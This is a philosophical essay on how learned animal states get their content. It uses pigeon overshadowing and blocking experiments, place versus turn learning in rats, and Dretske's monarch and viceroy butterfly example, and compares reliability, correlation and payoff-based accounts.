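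Salience depends on the stimulus, the learner and the task. Vila and Monroy adapted Reynolds's experiment for people, who had to find a hidden spot to escape from a collapsing Mayan temple on a computer screen. A corner of a triangle and a coloured glyph beside it both marked the spot. All four participants in the first experiment relied more on the glyph. In a second experiment, with the glyphs coloured differently, participants relied on the corner more than in the first. *Extremely low frequency magnetic field distracts zebrafish from a visual cognitive task* (2025) reviews older findings with animals. Quail that fell ill after drinking dyed, flavoured water relied on the colour and ignored the flavour, while rats did the reverse. Pigeons trained with a light and a sound together relied more on the light when working for food and more on the sound when working to avoid something unpleasant.

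The rule is only a first approximation. Under it, once the strengths settle at 0.75 and 0.25, no error remains, so further training should change nothing. But overshadowing faded with extended training in experiments cited by Schmidt and De Houwer, which measured how much a conditioned cue stopped animals from drinking. It was also weaker when the cue lasted longer or predicted the outcome less reliably. *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning* (2023) describes animal studies in which the effect reversed, with a more noticeable companion cue improving learning about the weaker one, and adds that learning theories have had trouble predicting when this will happen.

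### What the animal already knows

Suppose a pigeon first learns that plain red predicts food, until red has a strength of 1. The triangle then appears on the red key, and food comes as before. The total expectation is 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0, and the triangle gains 0.1 × 0 = 0 each time the bird sees it with food.

Leon Kamin reported this effect, called blocking, in 1969. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, by Maes, Boddez and colleagues, describes his experiment. One group of rats first received a noise followed by a shock to the feet. Then that group and a control group both received the noise and a light together, followed by the shock. When Kamin later presented the light alone, the control group showed strong fear of it and the first group showed little. Both groups had experienced the same number of pairings of light and shock, so the pairings alone could not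 explain the difference. Kamin suggested that animals learn only when something surprises them.

A defender of the contingency can partly account for this result. Over the whole history, the blocked cue and its partner were not coextensive. The imagined pigeon also got food for pecking plain red, so reward depended on red more than on the triangle. But the order of the trials matters too. Suppose a second bird has the same trials with the phases reversed, first the triangle on red and then plain red. In the first phase the triangle reaches 0.25 and red reaches 0.75. In the second phase red climbs to 1, and the triangle, which is absent, stays at 0.25. The two birds have had the same trials and rewards, but according to the rule the triangle has some control over the second bird and none over the first.

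Researchers dispute how far animals behave like this. Maes and colleagues tried to establish a reliable blocking procedure in rodents and reported fifteen failures. Fourteen of the experiments followed published studies more or less closely, and the last was an exact replication with a large sample. These were all the animal blocking studies that the senior researcher, Tom Beckers, had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early attempts that also failed. The team did not deny that blocking exists, but suspected that journals had made it look more robust than it is by publishing mostly successes.

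Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of the failures were to be expected. In ten of the fifteen experiments, the two competing cues came from the same sense, such as two sounds. According to several newer models, an animal tends to treat similar cues as one pattern rather than two separate signs. What it has learned about the first cue then carries over less to the pair, so the outcome stays partly surprising. In three other experiments, the control animals hardly responded to the test cue, so the blocked animals could not respond much less. Soto thought that the two remaining failures, both with mice, could easily be due to chance.

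Maes, Krypotos and colleagues replied in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that many published studies had found blocking with cues from the same sense. The newer models predict a complete absence of blocking only if one assumes that the animals merged the cues to an extreme degree, and the models gave no basis for predicting this in advance. Two of the three models Soto relied on also predict weak responding to the test cue in both groups, but in most of the experiments both groups responded strongly. This seems to rebut the claim that theory had predicted the failures, though merging may still have contributed to them.

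The dispute bears on Reynolds's pigeons because red and the triangle were both visual and appeared on the same key. A bird might have learned about the whole picture, which would add "white triangle on red" to the candidate contents. But extreme merging should make a bird respond weakly to each part alone or, in the model Soto helped develop, strongly to each. Neither prediction fits a bird that pecks at one part but not the other.

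### Breaking the correlation

An experimenter can train a pigeon to respond to red and not to the triangle by showing it four pictures on the key: a triangle on red, a circle on red, a triangle on green and a circle on green. The pigeon gets food for pecking the first two but never for pecking the others. By the end of training, the triangle on red and the circle on red must both predict food fully. This is possible only if the triangle and the circle have equal associative strength, so swapping one shape for the other doesn't change how the pigeon responds.

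Training can change which property of a stimulus controls a pigeon's pecking. In *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969), pigeons heard sounds of various pitches while they saw lights of various colours, and pecking was rewarded for only one combination. When either pitch or colour was then held constant while the other kept varying, the constant property lost much of its control over pecking. In a second experiment, Reynolds made the relevant property depend on the lighting. Pecking was rewarded under a green side lamp when the key showed a triangle, and under a yellow one when it showed red. The birds came to peck according to colour only when the yellow lamp was on.

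Discrimination training only partly solves the problem for a theory of content. It rules out "triangle" as a candidate for the bird trained on four pictures, because that bird's history, unlike the original bird's, contains triangles without food and food without triangles. But red is still coextensive with many other properties in that history. The rewarded keys were also not green, and they may have been dimmer than the green ones. They were all the shade of red the projector produced, and they were all red things inside a box. The experimenter can next vary brightness, then shade, then the box. Ten properties with two values each make 1,024 combinations, and however many the bird works through, someone can name an eleventh property that every rewarded key had and every unrewarded key lacked.

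Some properties always occur together. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides, so no training could reward a bird for one and not the other. Any difference between representing something as three-angled and representing it as three-sided would have to come from how the bird's brain works out the shape.

Further training also changes the bird. If Reynolds had put his two pigeons through the four-picture routine, both would presumably have ended up following colour, and nobody would have learned what the triangle bird's state represented beforehand. Even a test can have this effect. Two of the pigeons that Castro and colleagues trained never pecked at the perfectly predictive disc in their first days, and at one point each relied wholly on one of the imperfect discs. They switched to the perfectly predictive disc only after a test session had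 shown it to them without the others, and the researchers suspect that the test changed them.

### Whether a mindless process can tell properties apart

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini turned such cases into a general argument against natural selection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). An evolutionary explanation has to identify which trait was selected for, meaning which one was responsible for the creatures' success and didn't merely accompany the trait that was. When two traits always occur together, they have exactly the same record of survival. To determine which one mattered, we have to ask what would have happened if creatures had had only one of them. A breeder can consider that question, because a breeder has a mind and can think about one trait without the other, but natural selection has no mind and works only on what actually happens.

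Laws might still connect one of the traits, and not the other, with success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini doubted that any such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the rest of the creature and on its environment. They concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot distinguish the traits that were selected for from those that came along with them.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini regarded B. F. Skinner's theory of operant conditioning and Darwin's theory of natural selection as literally the same kind of theory. In both, variation arises more or less at random and the environment acts on it, by strengthening behaviour that brings reward or preserving organisms that survive. They thought both theories also had the same gap. When a pigeon is rewarded for pecking a red key with a triangle on it, nothing in that event singles out the red or the triangle. In their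 view, Skinner's theory had neglected what goes on inside the animal, and Darwin's followers were making a parallel mistake.

Many philosophers replied that selection is causal, and that one of two correlated properties can be a cause while the other is not. Elliott Sober gave the standard illustration in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). A child's toy contains balls of several sizes and a series of sieves. Only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. Shaking the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because size determines which balls fit through the holes. Repainting the balls wouldn't change which ones reach the bottom. This kind of selection doesn't require a mind. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied similarly in their review of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, and Shea gave the same kind of answer to Fodor about the frog, that a thing's being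 small and black never fed it.

This is a good reply to the general argument. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini are right that, to find out which property was the cause, we need to consider what would have happened, but it doesn't follow that the process itself must involve considering this. Whether the reply also settles what a learned state represents depends on whether one of the correlated properties was the cause, and on what it caused.

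In Reynolds's experiment, neither red nor the triangle caused the food to come. The control equipment selected the picture and separately determined whether a peck could operate the feeder. Pecking would still have produced food if the red filter had slipped out, leaving only the triangle, or if someone had loaded the wrong slide and put a circle on red. With respect to the food, both properties are like the green paint on the small balls. The causal reply does identify a property on which the food depended, which is that the key was connected to the feeder, but this property was the same for both birds. The defender of the contingency can therefore give the two birds' states a shared content, but has no reason to call one of them a representation of red.

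Red caused the pecking in one bird and the triangle caused it in the other, at least by the time of the test. This difference is as real as the one between size and colour in the toy. Red and the triangle had always appeared together during training, so a mindless process did end up treating two coextensive properties differently. But the difference came from the birds, because reward strengthened whatever each bird was already most disposed to notice. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini could fairly say that this is what they meant about the inside of the animal.

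This difference is not enough for Dretske's account, on which learning recruits a state because of what it indicates. In the colour bird, learning recruited a state that red triggers. During training, that state indicated the triangle as reliably as it indicated red, and it indicated red no better than the triangle bird's state did. It differed from the triangle bird's state in that red produced it, and red was more salient to this pigeon than the triangle was. A theorist who wants the content to be "red" therefore has to appeal to what the state responds to, as Neander does, and let the learner's make-up help fix the content.

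Whether the colour bird made a mistake depends on which content we assign to its state. During the test, it pecked at a plain red key while the food was switched off. Its state was correct if it represented red, but false if it represented that pecking would bring food.

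## The maze rat that can learn a place or a turn

Reynolds's two pigeons came to rely on different properties after the same training. A single rat can learn two different things from the same maze training and keep both.

The maze is shaped like a plus sign, with arms pointing north, south, east and west. Suppose a rat always starts at the end of the south arm, a barrier closes the north arm, and there is always food at the end of the west arm. At the junction, the rat has to turn left to reach the food. It could learn to go to the west arm or to turn left. Every rewarded run is both a left turn and a trip to the west arm, so this is another case of the coextension problem.

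A probe test distinguishes the two. The experimenter starts the trained rat from the north arm and closes the south arm. The rat now faces south, so the west arm is on its right. Psychologists call a rat that goes to the west arm a place learner. A rat that turns left again ends up in the east arm, and they call it a response learner, because a "response" in this literature is a learned movement.

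### Two kinds of learning in one rat

The maze came out of a dispute about what animals learn. Clark Hull thought they learn connections between stimuli and movements, while Edward Tolman thought they form something like a map of their surroundings. In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to find food in the maze, starting from both its north and south ends. One group always found food in the same arm, so it had to turn left from one start and right from the other. For a second group, the food moved so that the same turn was always correct. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that all the rats in the first group achieved ten errorless runs in a row, but only three of the eight in the second group did so within 72 trials.

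Tolman and his colleagues concluded that going to a place comes more naturally to a rat than making a turn. Other laboratories soon found the reverse. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in experimental conditions. For example, rats tend to rely on place when there is plenty to see around the maze and on turns when there is little.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine differentially affects expression of place*, looked for the two kinds of learning in the brain. They trained rats to run from one start box to one baited arm, four times a day for 14 days. On days 8 and 16, each rat had one probe trial from the opposite start box. Three minutes before each probe, the researchers injected saline or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences nearby brain tissue, into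 either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus on both sides of the brain.

| Injection before the probe | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Saline | Trained place | Trained turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Trained turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Trained place | Trained place |

Between the two probes, the saline rats switched from going to the trained place to making the trained turn. The most informative result is in the bottom right corner. By day 16 an untreated rat would usually make the trained turn, but rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the trained place. They still remembered where the food was, and although that memory had stopped guiding their behaviour, it guided it again when the caudate was silenced.

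Whyte reports that Chang and Gold saw the same change in six rats in 2003. Five of the six went to the trained place on a probe after 20 trials. The preference was reversed on probes after 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials.

Researchers can also alter when rats switch from going to the trained place to making the trained turn. In *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain*, Packard describes a 1999 experiment in which rats received glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, after some of their early training sessions. Rats that received it in the hippocampus were still going to the trained place on day 16, while those that received it in the caudate nucleus were already making the trained turn on day 8.

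### Asking the question of each vehicle

The reinforcement contingency was the same in both weeks, with the same starting box and food in the same arm. Yet in the second week a different state came to guide the rats. On day 16, the rat's behaviour suggests that it represents a turn, but the effect of lidocaine suggests that it represents a place. The natural conclusion is that the rat has two states with different contents, and that we have to ask separately what each vehicle represents.

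This differs from the competition between red and the triangle, in which each cue gained strength at the other's expense. *Place versus response learning revisited*, a study of rats in a maze with arms like the spokes of a wheel, found that well-trained rats had learned both the place and the response strongly. Any competition between the two therefore need not leave either weak.

None of the rewarded runs began in the north, so reward never favoured returning to the west arm over turning left, or the reverse. One could object that the history therefore gives no grounds for assigning different contents. But the two states worked differently, even though both led the rat to the same food by the same route. One used what the rat could see of the room, and would have produced a right turn if the rat had started on the other side. The other produced a left turn at the junction wherever the junction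 was. These differences were present during the rewarded runs, although nobody could see them until the probe. If content depends on how a state helped to bring about success, the two states can differ in content even though they succeeded on exactly the same occasions.

Shea offers some support for this. He holds that when a stage of processing has several incompatible states with different effects, those states should generally have different contents. The rat's two states can presumably occur together, so this constraint does not strictly apply to them. His reasoning about the layers of the sorting network ALCOVE applies better to the rat, though he allows exceptions to it.

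The change of control also bears on Dretske's idea that learning recruits a state as a cause of movement. By day 16, the place state normally no longer caused the rat's turns. It is more plausible that the state kept a function it had acquired on earlier runs than that it lost its content during the second week and regained it within three minutes of an injection, which would follow if a state had to be in control to have content. It is harder to say when the turn state acquired its function. Rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no preference on day 8, so the turn state was apparently still too weak to guide them, though it was growing stronger. Either it already contributed something to the rewarded runs, or it acquired its function only later, when it had begun to contribute.

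Not everyone will agree that the turn state represents anything. Hull would have said that the junction just triggers a turn. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, found that the two states are not equally sensitive to a change in the value of the expected food, which is some evidence that they function differently. If the turn state is only a habit, then training gave the rat one representation and one habit. We would still be wrong to infer the rat's only representation from the habit that happened to control its behaviour on day 16.

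Separating the vehicles also makes it easier to say whether the rat has made a mistake. Suppose a saline rat turns left on the second probe and ends up in the east arm, which has never held food. If its place state represents that food is in the west arm, then the turn state caused the mistake, not the place state. The turn state either wrongly represented that food lay to the left or was an instruction to turn left that no longer suited the circumstances.

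Lidocaine in the hippocampus stopped rats from choosing the trained place, so they needed the hippocampus to make that choice. This does not show that a state of the hippocampus alone is the vehicle that carries the content, or that the content is about a place.

### What "that place" could be

A rat that goes to the west arm heads west whether it starts from the south or the north. The probe therefore cannot show whether the rat is returning to a place or setting off in a familiar direction. Silencing the hippocampus doesn't settle this either, because rats with damage there have trouble with tasks that require a constant direction as well as those that require a constant place.

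Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews made this criticism of Tolman's experiment in 1949 and addressed it by moving the maze. Suppose the experimenter slides the whole maze west until its east arm lies where its west arm used to be. A rat starting from the south now has to turn right to reach the old place, while a rat that has learned to head west, or to turn left, will go the other way. Blodgett and his colleagues found that when the maze moved like this between trials, rats had great difficulty learning to return to a fixed place but learned a constant turn or a constant direction fairly easily.

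Whyte applied the same idea to probe tests. She trained 33 rats to swim from a fixed starting point to a hidden platform in a water-filled maze, always making the same turn. After 16 trials and again after 64, she moved the maze or the starting point in one of four ways and recorded which arm each rat entered first.

| Change before the probe | The two arms matched | First choices after 16 trials | First choices after 64 trials |
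|---|---|---|---|
| Maze moved sideways | Place / turn and direction | 4 / 4 | 0 / 8 |
| Maze moved and rotated by 90° | Place / turn | 1 / 8 | 0 / 9 |
| Start from the opposite side | Place and direction / turn | 2 / 6 | 7 / 1 |
| Maze moved sideways, start from the opposite side | Direction / place and turn | 2 / 6 | 4 / 4 |

The rats had most likely learned a direction. The third row, which is the probe that Packard and McGaugh used, would by itself suggest that most of them ended up as place learners, but the first two rows are strong evidence against this. In those rows, no rat chose the trained place at the end when that meant giving up the trained turn. In the last row, first choices were evenly divided, but the rats spent more time in the arm that matched the direction.

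The third row also shows a change in the opposite order from Packard and McGaugh's, from the turn to the place or direction, so more training does not always make rats rely on the turn. Goodman notes that rats in water often rely on turns at first, and suggests that the stress of swimming may be part of the reason.

Rats can learn to return to a fixed place if the maze rotates between trials instead of sliding. In Whyte's second experiment, all eight rats trained with a rotating maze reached 18 correct trials out of 20, while only one of eight did so with a sliding maze. But a rat in a rotating maze could succeed without representing the place, by learning one turn for when it starts out facing north and another for when it starts out facing east. Experiments by Peckford suggest that rats have a sense of direction they could use to do this. The rats had to see the room to get their bearings,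 and they chose less accurately if it was already dark when they arrived.

The best evidence that some rats learn a position in the room comes from a round pool without arms. In *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*, Hamilton, Akers and colleagues trained rats to find a platform hidden just under the surface, starting from four points around the edge. They filled the pool almost to the brim, so that its wall was hardly noticeable. After training, they removed the platform, moved the pool by half its width, and watched where each rat searched. In separate groups of eight, seven rats preferred the platform's old position in the room after 12 training trials, four did after 24, and none did after 36. The others searched where the platform had been relative to the pool. The preference after 12 trials was weak and fell just short of statistical significance, but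 the change with training was clear on three of the four measures.

Hamilton and colleagues describe this as a change from place to direction, but no single compass direction led to the platform from all four starting points. The later rats might have learned a separate heading for each starting point. They might instead have learned one position within the pool and used the room to identify it, a possibility Hamilton and colleagues raise themselves. Moving the pool can distinguish learning a position in the room from learning a position in the pool, but another test is needed to distinguish learning a position in the pool from learning a set of headings.

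Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, came closer to observing the vehicle itself. Their rats searched a square arena for food buried in one of six sand-filled wells, and the correct well changed from day to day. Some rats learned to find it from several starting boxes, so they had to use the surroundings. Others started from a single box each day and learned a route relative to their own bodies. With curtains around the arena, the first group searched almost at random, while the second did as well as before. Switching off part of the hippocampus just before the rats set out also caused errors only in the task that depended on the surroundings.

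The researchers also recorded hippocampal neurons during the ten seconds before a rat left the box. In rats that used the surroundings, most of the active cells that corresponded to any well corresponded to only one, while in the other rats they often corresponded to two or more. Cells corresponding to the correct well were more likely to be active before a correct choice than before a mistake. The rats that used the surroundings could also find the well from a box they had not started from earlier that day, so they were not relying on one remembered heading. This is good evidence for a state that represents a destination. But the rats that had learned a route also had hippocampal cells that fired at particular places, even though they did not need that part of the hippocampus to choose correctly, so a state can correlate with a place without guiding the rat there.

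None of this distinguishes learning a position in the room from learning a position relative to landmarks. In a 1947 study, Blodgett and McCutchan placed a single landmark, a reflective disc, near the maze and later moved it to the other side of the room. Most of their rats kept making the trained turn, but Goodman points out that a rat that followed the disc might have learned only to run towards it. With many landmarks, a rat could instead have learned where the food was in relation to all of them. Whyte describes recordings in which hippocampal cells changed where they fired when experimenters rotated the landmarks, but mostly kept firing in the same parts of the maze when experimenters slid the maze sideways. The cells were therefore sensitive to both the landmarks and the maze itself.

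Looking at separate vehicles thus removes the choice between a place and a turn, and could remove some of the others. A rat halfway through Hamilton's training might have one state for a position in the room and another for a position in the pool. But this approach cannot settle every case, because a single state may still have several equally good candidates for its content. Shea thinks the rat's map of its surroundings may be indeterminate between absolute locations and locations relative to landmarks, because either kind could explain equally well how the rat finds its way. That seems right for a rat whose room never changed. Moving the landmarks later would show which kind of location its state responds to, but during training the food stayed in the same position relative to both the room and the landmarks.

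## The bird that learns to avoid monarch butterflies

The competing descriptions of what the rat had learned in the maze were all true on every rewarded run. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* contains an example in which some of the competing descriptions are true without the others during the learning itself. Monarch butterflies store a noxious substance from the milkweed they feed on. A bird that eats a monarch finds it foul and quickly learns to avoid monarchs. Viceroys have evolved to look like monarchs but, on the traditional account, store no poison. The bird avoids them too. Biologists have since revised this account, but the philosophical argument is easier to follow in its original form.

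Dretske's account of recruitment works the same way for the bird as for the rats, although the bird learns from punishment rather than reward. An internal state, C, occurs when the bird sees a monarch, and learning makes C a cause of avoidance. Lockery and Stich add that the bird has eaten a viceroy or two without ill effects, as well as a monarch that happened to contain no poison. They ask whether C represents noxious monarchs, all monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys.

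### Three answers and their costs

Dretske's rule is that C represents the condition whose indication explains why C causes the movement. Only noxious monarchs punished the bird, so by this rule C represents noxious monarchs. Lockery and Stich reject this answer because harmless monarchs trigger C just as poisonous ones do. They raise the same objection in the case of the rat whose presses bring food on only some flashes of the light. But their own account of human belief weakens this objection. In their example, Fred may believe the gem in his wife's ring is a diamond even if he has no idea how to tell diamonds from fakes. If Fred can have a belief about something he cannot identify, perhaps the bird can too. However, the bird has nothing comparable to Fred's knowledge of the word "diamond" or his ability to ask a jeweller.

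The answer most people would probably give, that C represents monarchs, is the hardest to justify. If we include harmless monarchs because the bird cannot tell them from noxious ones, we have to include viceroys for the same reason. If we exclude viceroys because they never made the bird ill, we have to exclude harmless monarchs as well.

If C represents "monarch or viceroy", it is never wrong, because that description fits everything that triggers it. This is the disjunction problem. The word "or" makes the content sound stranger than it is. Roche and Sober make this point in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* about a frog that snaps at both flies and pellets, whose state we could describe as representing a small dark object. We could likewise say that C represents a butterfly with a certain orange and black pattern, which sounds more natural but still makes C right every time.

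Lockery and Stich suspect that the study of animals may not need an answer. To explain why one hungry bird avoids viceroys while another of the same species eats them, we have to mention that C indicates both kinds of butterfly where the first bird lives, and that learning has connected C to avoidance. We can give this explanation, which appeals to the bird's history, without saying that the bird has made a mistake. They leave open for future research whether notions such as belief and misrepresentation would explain anything more.

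### Broader contents and fewer errors

To compare the candidates, suppose that C occurs 100 times while the bird is learning, triggered by 70 noxious monarchs, 10 harmless monarchs and 20 harmless viceroys. The reliability of C for a given content is the share of these occasions on which that content is true.

| Proposed content | Occasions when true | Reliability | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noxious monarch | 70 | 0.7 | 30 |
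| Monarch | 80 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Monarch or viceroy | 100 | 1 | 0 |

Every noxious monarch is a monarch, and every monarch is a monarch or a viceroy, so reliability cannot fall as we move down the table. In general, if A entails B, then P(A | C) ≤ P(B | C). Choosing the most reliable content would therefore never lead us to prefer a narrower content to a broader one. It would also give us no reason to stop at "monarch or viceroy", since "butterfly" and "insect" were also true on all 100 occasions.

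Dretske's definition of indication requires perfect reliability. By this standard, C indicated only one of the three candidates, "monarch or viceroy". But Dretske also says that C represents the condition that explains its recruitment, and that condition was the presence of a noxious monarch. None of the three candidates therefore meets both requirements.

In an earlier theory, from 1981, Dretske made room for error by requiring perfect reliability only during a training period, as Roche and Sober note in *Disjunction and Distality*. That doesn't help with this bird, because it met the viceroys and the harmless monarchs during its training. (Fodor pressed a different objection about lookalikes that turn up only afterwards.)

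### When avoidance pays

A state can be useful even if it is often wrong. Let m be the value to the bird of eating a harmless butterfly, and let s be the cost of the sickness that follows a noxious one. A bird that avoids all 100 insects gives up 30 meals and escapes 70 bouts of sickness. Avoidance therefore pays when 70s > 30m, which means when a bout of sickness costs more than about 0.43 of a meal. More generally, if p is the probability that an insect that triggers C is noxious, avoidance pays when

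ps > (1 − p)m, or equivalently p > m/(m + s)

If sickness is as bad for the bird as losing 19 meals, this threshold is 0.05. Avoidance would then be worthwhile even if 94 of every 100 insects were harmless, although C would be wrong 94 per cent of the time if it meant "noxious monarch". If sickness is only as bad as losing a quarter of a meal, the threshold is 0.8, and the bird in the table would do better to eat everything. How reliable a state must be to be worth having therefore depends on how bad sickness is compared with losing a meal.

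Philosophers call this the "better safe than sorry" argument and use it against the idea that natural selection favours animals that represent the world correctly. Bence Nanay generalises it using Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two kinds of reliability. One kind, which the table measures, is how often the content is true when the state occurs. The other is how often the state occurs when the content is true. Improving one can make the other worse.

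Suppose the 70 noxious monarchs in the table were the only ones the bird met, so that C never missed one. A second bird meets the same 100 insects but has a more selective state, which occurs only when the monarch pattern is very clear. This state responds to 56 of the noxious monarchs, 8 of the harmless ones and no viceroys. Its reliability is 56/64, or 0.875, for "noxious monarch" and 1 for "monarch". By Dretske's strict standard, the second bird's state indicates monarchs and the first bird's does not. But the second bird eats 14 noxious monarchs that the first bird avoids, and gets 22 extra meals. It does worse than the first whenever 14s > 22m, that is, when the harm from one sickness is greater than the benefit of about 1.6 meals.

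These figures help to explain why Godfrey-Smith concluded in 1992 that Dretske could not link correlation to function in the way he wanted. Whether a state is worth recruiting depends on how well the animal does with it, which in turn depends on how common the different insects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A state can therefore acquire the job of protecting a bird from noxious monarchs without being a good indicator of them. Like many critics, Godfrey-Smith also thought that Dretske's demand for a probability of one was too strong. Relaxing the demand does not restore the link, because whatever lower level we choose, a state that falls below it can still be worth having, depending on the harm from each kind of mistake.

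Nanay defends a middle position, that correct representation is an advantage when the representation directly guides action. The figures are consistent with this in one respect, since whenever the bird avoids an insect, it does better if the insect really is a noxious monarch. The trade-off arises because this bird can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other, whereas a bird with sharper eyes could reduce both at once.

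### Stich's map

Stich used the same butterflies to raise a difficulty about indication itself. He imagined a species of bird that lives across a whole state. Monarchs and viceroys are both common at one end, but viceroys gradually thin out until there are only monarchs at the other. C indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but where viceroys are common they trigger C too, so it indicates "monarch or viceroy" instead. Stich saw no principled way to say where the change occurs. If a bird in the middle avoids one of the rare viceroys there, it may have mistaken the butterfly for a monarch or correctly represented it as a monarch or viceroy.

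Requiring perfect reliability does not always settle what C indicates. A single viceroy would be enough to change what C indicates, but Dretske allowed that a sign may be reliable only in an animal's natural habitat. A ringing doorbell can indicate a visitor in Dretske's neighbourhood even if animals press the doorbells in other neighbourhoods. Whether a viceroy fifty miles away matters to a bird therefore depends on where the bird's habitat ends, and habitats often have no definite edge. If we tolerate a few exceptions instead, we have to say how few. Roche and Sober raise this worry about any theory that requires only a high probability, since they see no reason to set the threshold at 0.95 rather than 0.949.

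This may not seem very serious, since a defender of Dretske could say that the birds at the two ends of the state have definite contents and only those in the middle do not. Similarly, some people are clearly tall even though there is no exact height at which people become tall.

More troubling, the map implies that the content of C could differ between two birds at opposite ends of the state, even if they had the same kind of brain, ate the same number of monarchs, got equally sick and never saw a viceroy. The content would differ because viceroys were common near only one of the birds. A success-based theory such as Millikan's avoids this result, because avoiding a butterfly helped the birds only when it was noxious, and this was true at both ends of the state. C would represent something noxious everywhere, and avoiding a harmless viceroy would always be a mistake. Stich's gradient is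 therefore a problem for theories that tie content to reliable correlation, but not for every theory that ties content to learning.

### When a narrower content fits better

Reliability always favours the broader content, but there are other ways to measure how well a state matches a condition. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, consider the theory that a belief has a content precisely when the two are positively correlated. This requires only that the condition be more probable given the belief than without it, so the belief can be false. In the bird's case, all three candidate contents are positively correlated with C, so on this theory C would have all three, two of which can be false.

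To get a single content, we might choose the condition that correlates most strongly with C. Roche and Sober consider a theory of this kind that uses Pearson's correlation coefficient. For a proposed content X, it is

r = [P(X and C) − P(X)P(C)] / √[P(X)P(not X)P(C)P(not C)]

The coefficient is 1 when X and C always occur together and 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike reliability, it also depends on how often X is true when C does not occur. Suppose the bird sees 1,000 insects, of which the same 100 trigger C, and that it sees no other monarchs. In one version, the 20 viceroys that trigger C are the only viceroys it sees. In another, it sees 200 viceroys, and some feature of the other 180 keeps them from triggering C.

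| Proposed content | Reliability | r, if all 20 viceroys trigger C | r, if 20 of 200 viceroys trigger C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noxious monarch | 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Monarch | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Monarch or viceroy | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

In the second version, "monarch", the answer most people would give, has the strongest correlation. The 100 insects that triggered C were the same in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the viceroys that did not trigger it. A disjunctive content therefore does not always have the strongest correlation, but it does in the first version. That version is closer to Dretske's story, in which the bird cannot tell viceroys from monarchs.

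Roche and Sober also show that choosing the strongest correlation cannot solve the distality problem. They examined eight basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both. The test was very lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right result on at least one possible set of probabilities, however unrealistic.

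Roche and Sober also make an argument about payoffs, in which they compare two imaginary frogs. One has a single state for "fly or pellet" and eats whenever the state occurs, so it is never wrong. The other has one state for flies and another for pellets, and it sometimes confuses them. The second frog can do better despite its errors, because it refuses some of the pellets.

The same can happen with birds. Suppose a bird loses two meals each time it gets sick, and compare a bird that avoids all 100 butterflies with one that tries to tell the two species apart and eats the ones it takes for viceroys. The second bird mistakes half of the 20 viceroys for monarchs and 5 per cent of the 80 monarchs for viceroys. On average, it gains 10.5 meals by eating 10 viceroys and 0.5 harmless monarchs, and loses 7 meals by getting sick 3.5 times. It ends up 3.5 meals better off than the first bird, even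 though it made 14 mistakes and the first bird made none.

This shows that a history of success is compatible with frequent error, so we should not prefer a content merely because it makes an animal right more often. But the argument works only if we already know what each animal's states represent. Someone could say that the second bird's two states mean only "looks more like a monarch" and "looks more like a viceroy", in which case the same behaviour would involve no mistakes. Roche and Sober acknowledge this limit. They ask what counts as evidence that a state has a certain content, and leave aside what makes it have that content.

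Roche and Sober propose assessing such evidence with the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical method for estimating how well a model will predict new data. They score a model by fitting it to the data, taking the natural logarithm of the probability it then gives to those data, and subtracting the number of its adjustable parameters. Consider one model in which only monarchs make C more likely, and another in which monarchs and viceroys do so equally. The two are equally complex, so the one that fits the data better scores higher. For the bird that sees 200 viceroys, the logarithm is about −96 for the first model and −182 for the second, so the narrower hypothesis scores higher. For the bird that sees only 20, it is −96 for the first and 0 for the second, so the broader one scores higher. To draw a conclusion about content, they assume that a state means whatever makes it more likely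 to occur, though they do not claim that this is an adequate theory.

### Accepting that the content is indeterminate

The question of what C represents may have no single right answer. Bergman (2021) defends this view in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* and calls it indeterminacy realism. Bergman's main example is a frog whose state acquired its function through evolution. Some teleosemantic theories hold that learning can also give a state its function, so the view extends naturally to the bird.

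Bergman first compares indeterminate content with vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from people who are not, but we communicate well with the word "bald", and it would be wrong to apply it to someone with a full head of hair. Bergman contrasts this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, in which a speaker's past use of a word places no limit on what it could mean, which would make meaning impossible. The indeterminacy of the bird's state is more like that of "bald". C might represent noxious monarchs, monarchs, or butterflies with a certain pattern, but nobody would suggest that it represents owls.

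Bergman's positive argument develops an earlier one by Papineau. It starts from the fact that philosophers disagree even about what a correct theory should say in simple cases. They expect content both to make sense of what an animal does and to reflect what the animal can tell apart. Bergman cites an analysis by Manolo Martínez on which these expectations correspond to two different quantities, the value to the animal of the state's being true and the probability that the state is true when it occurs.

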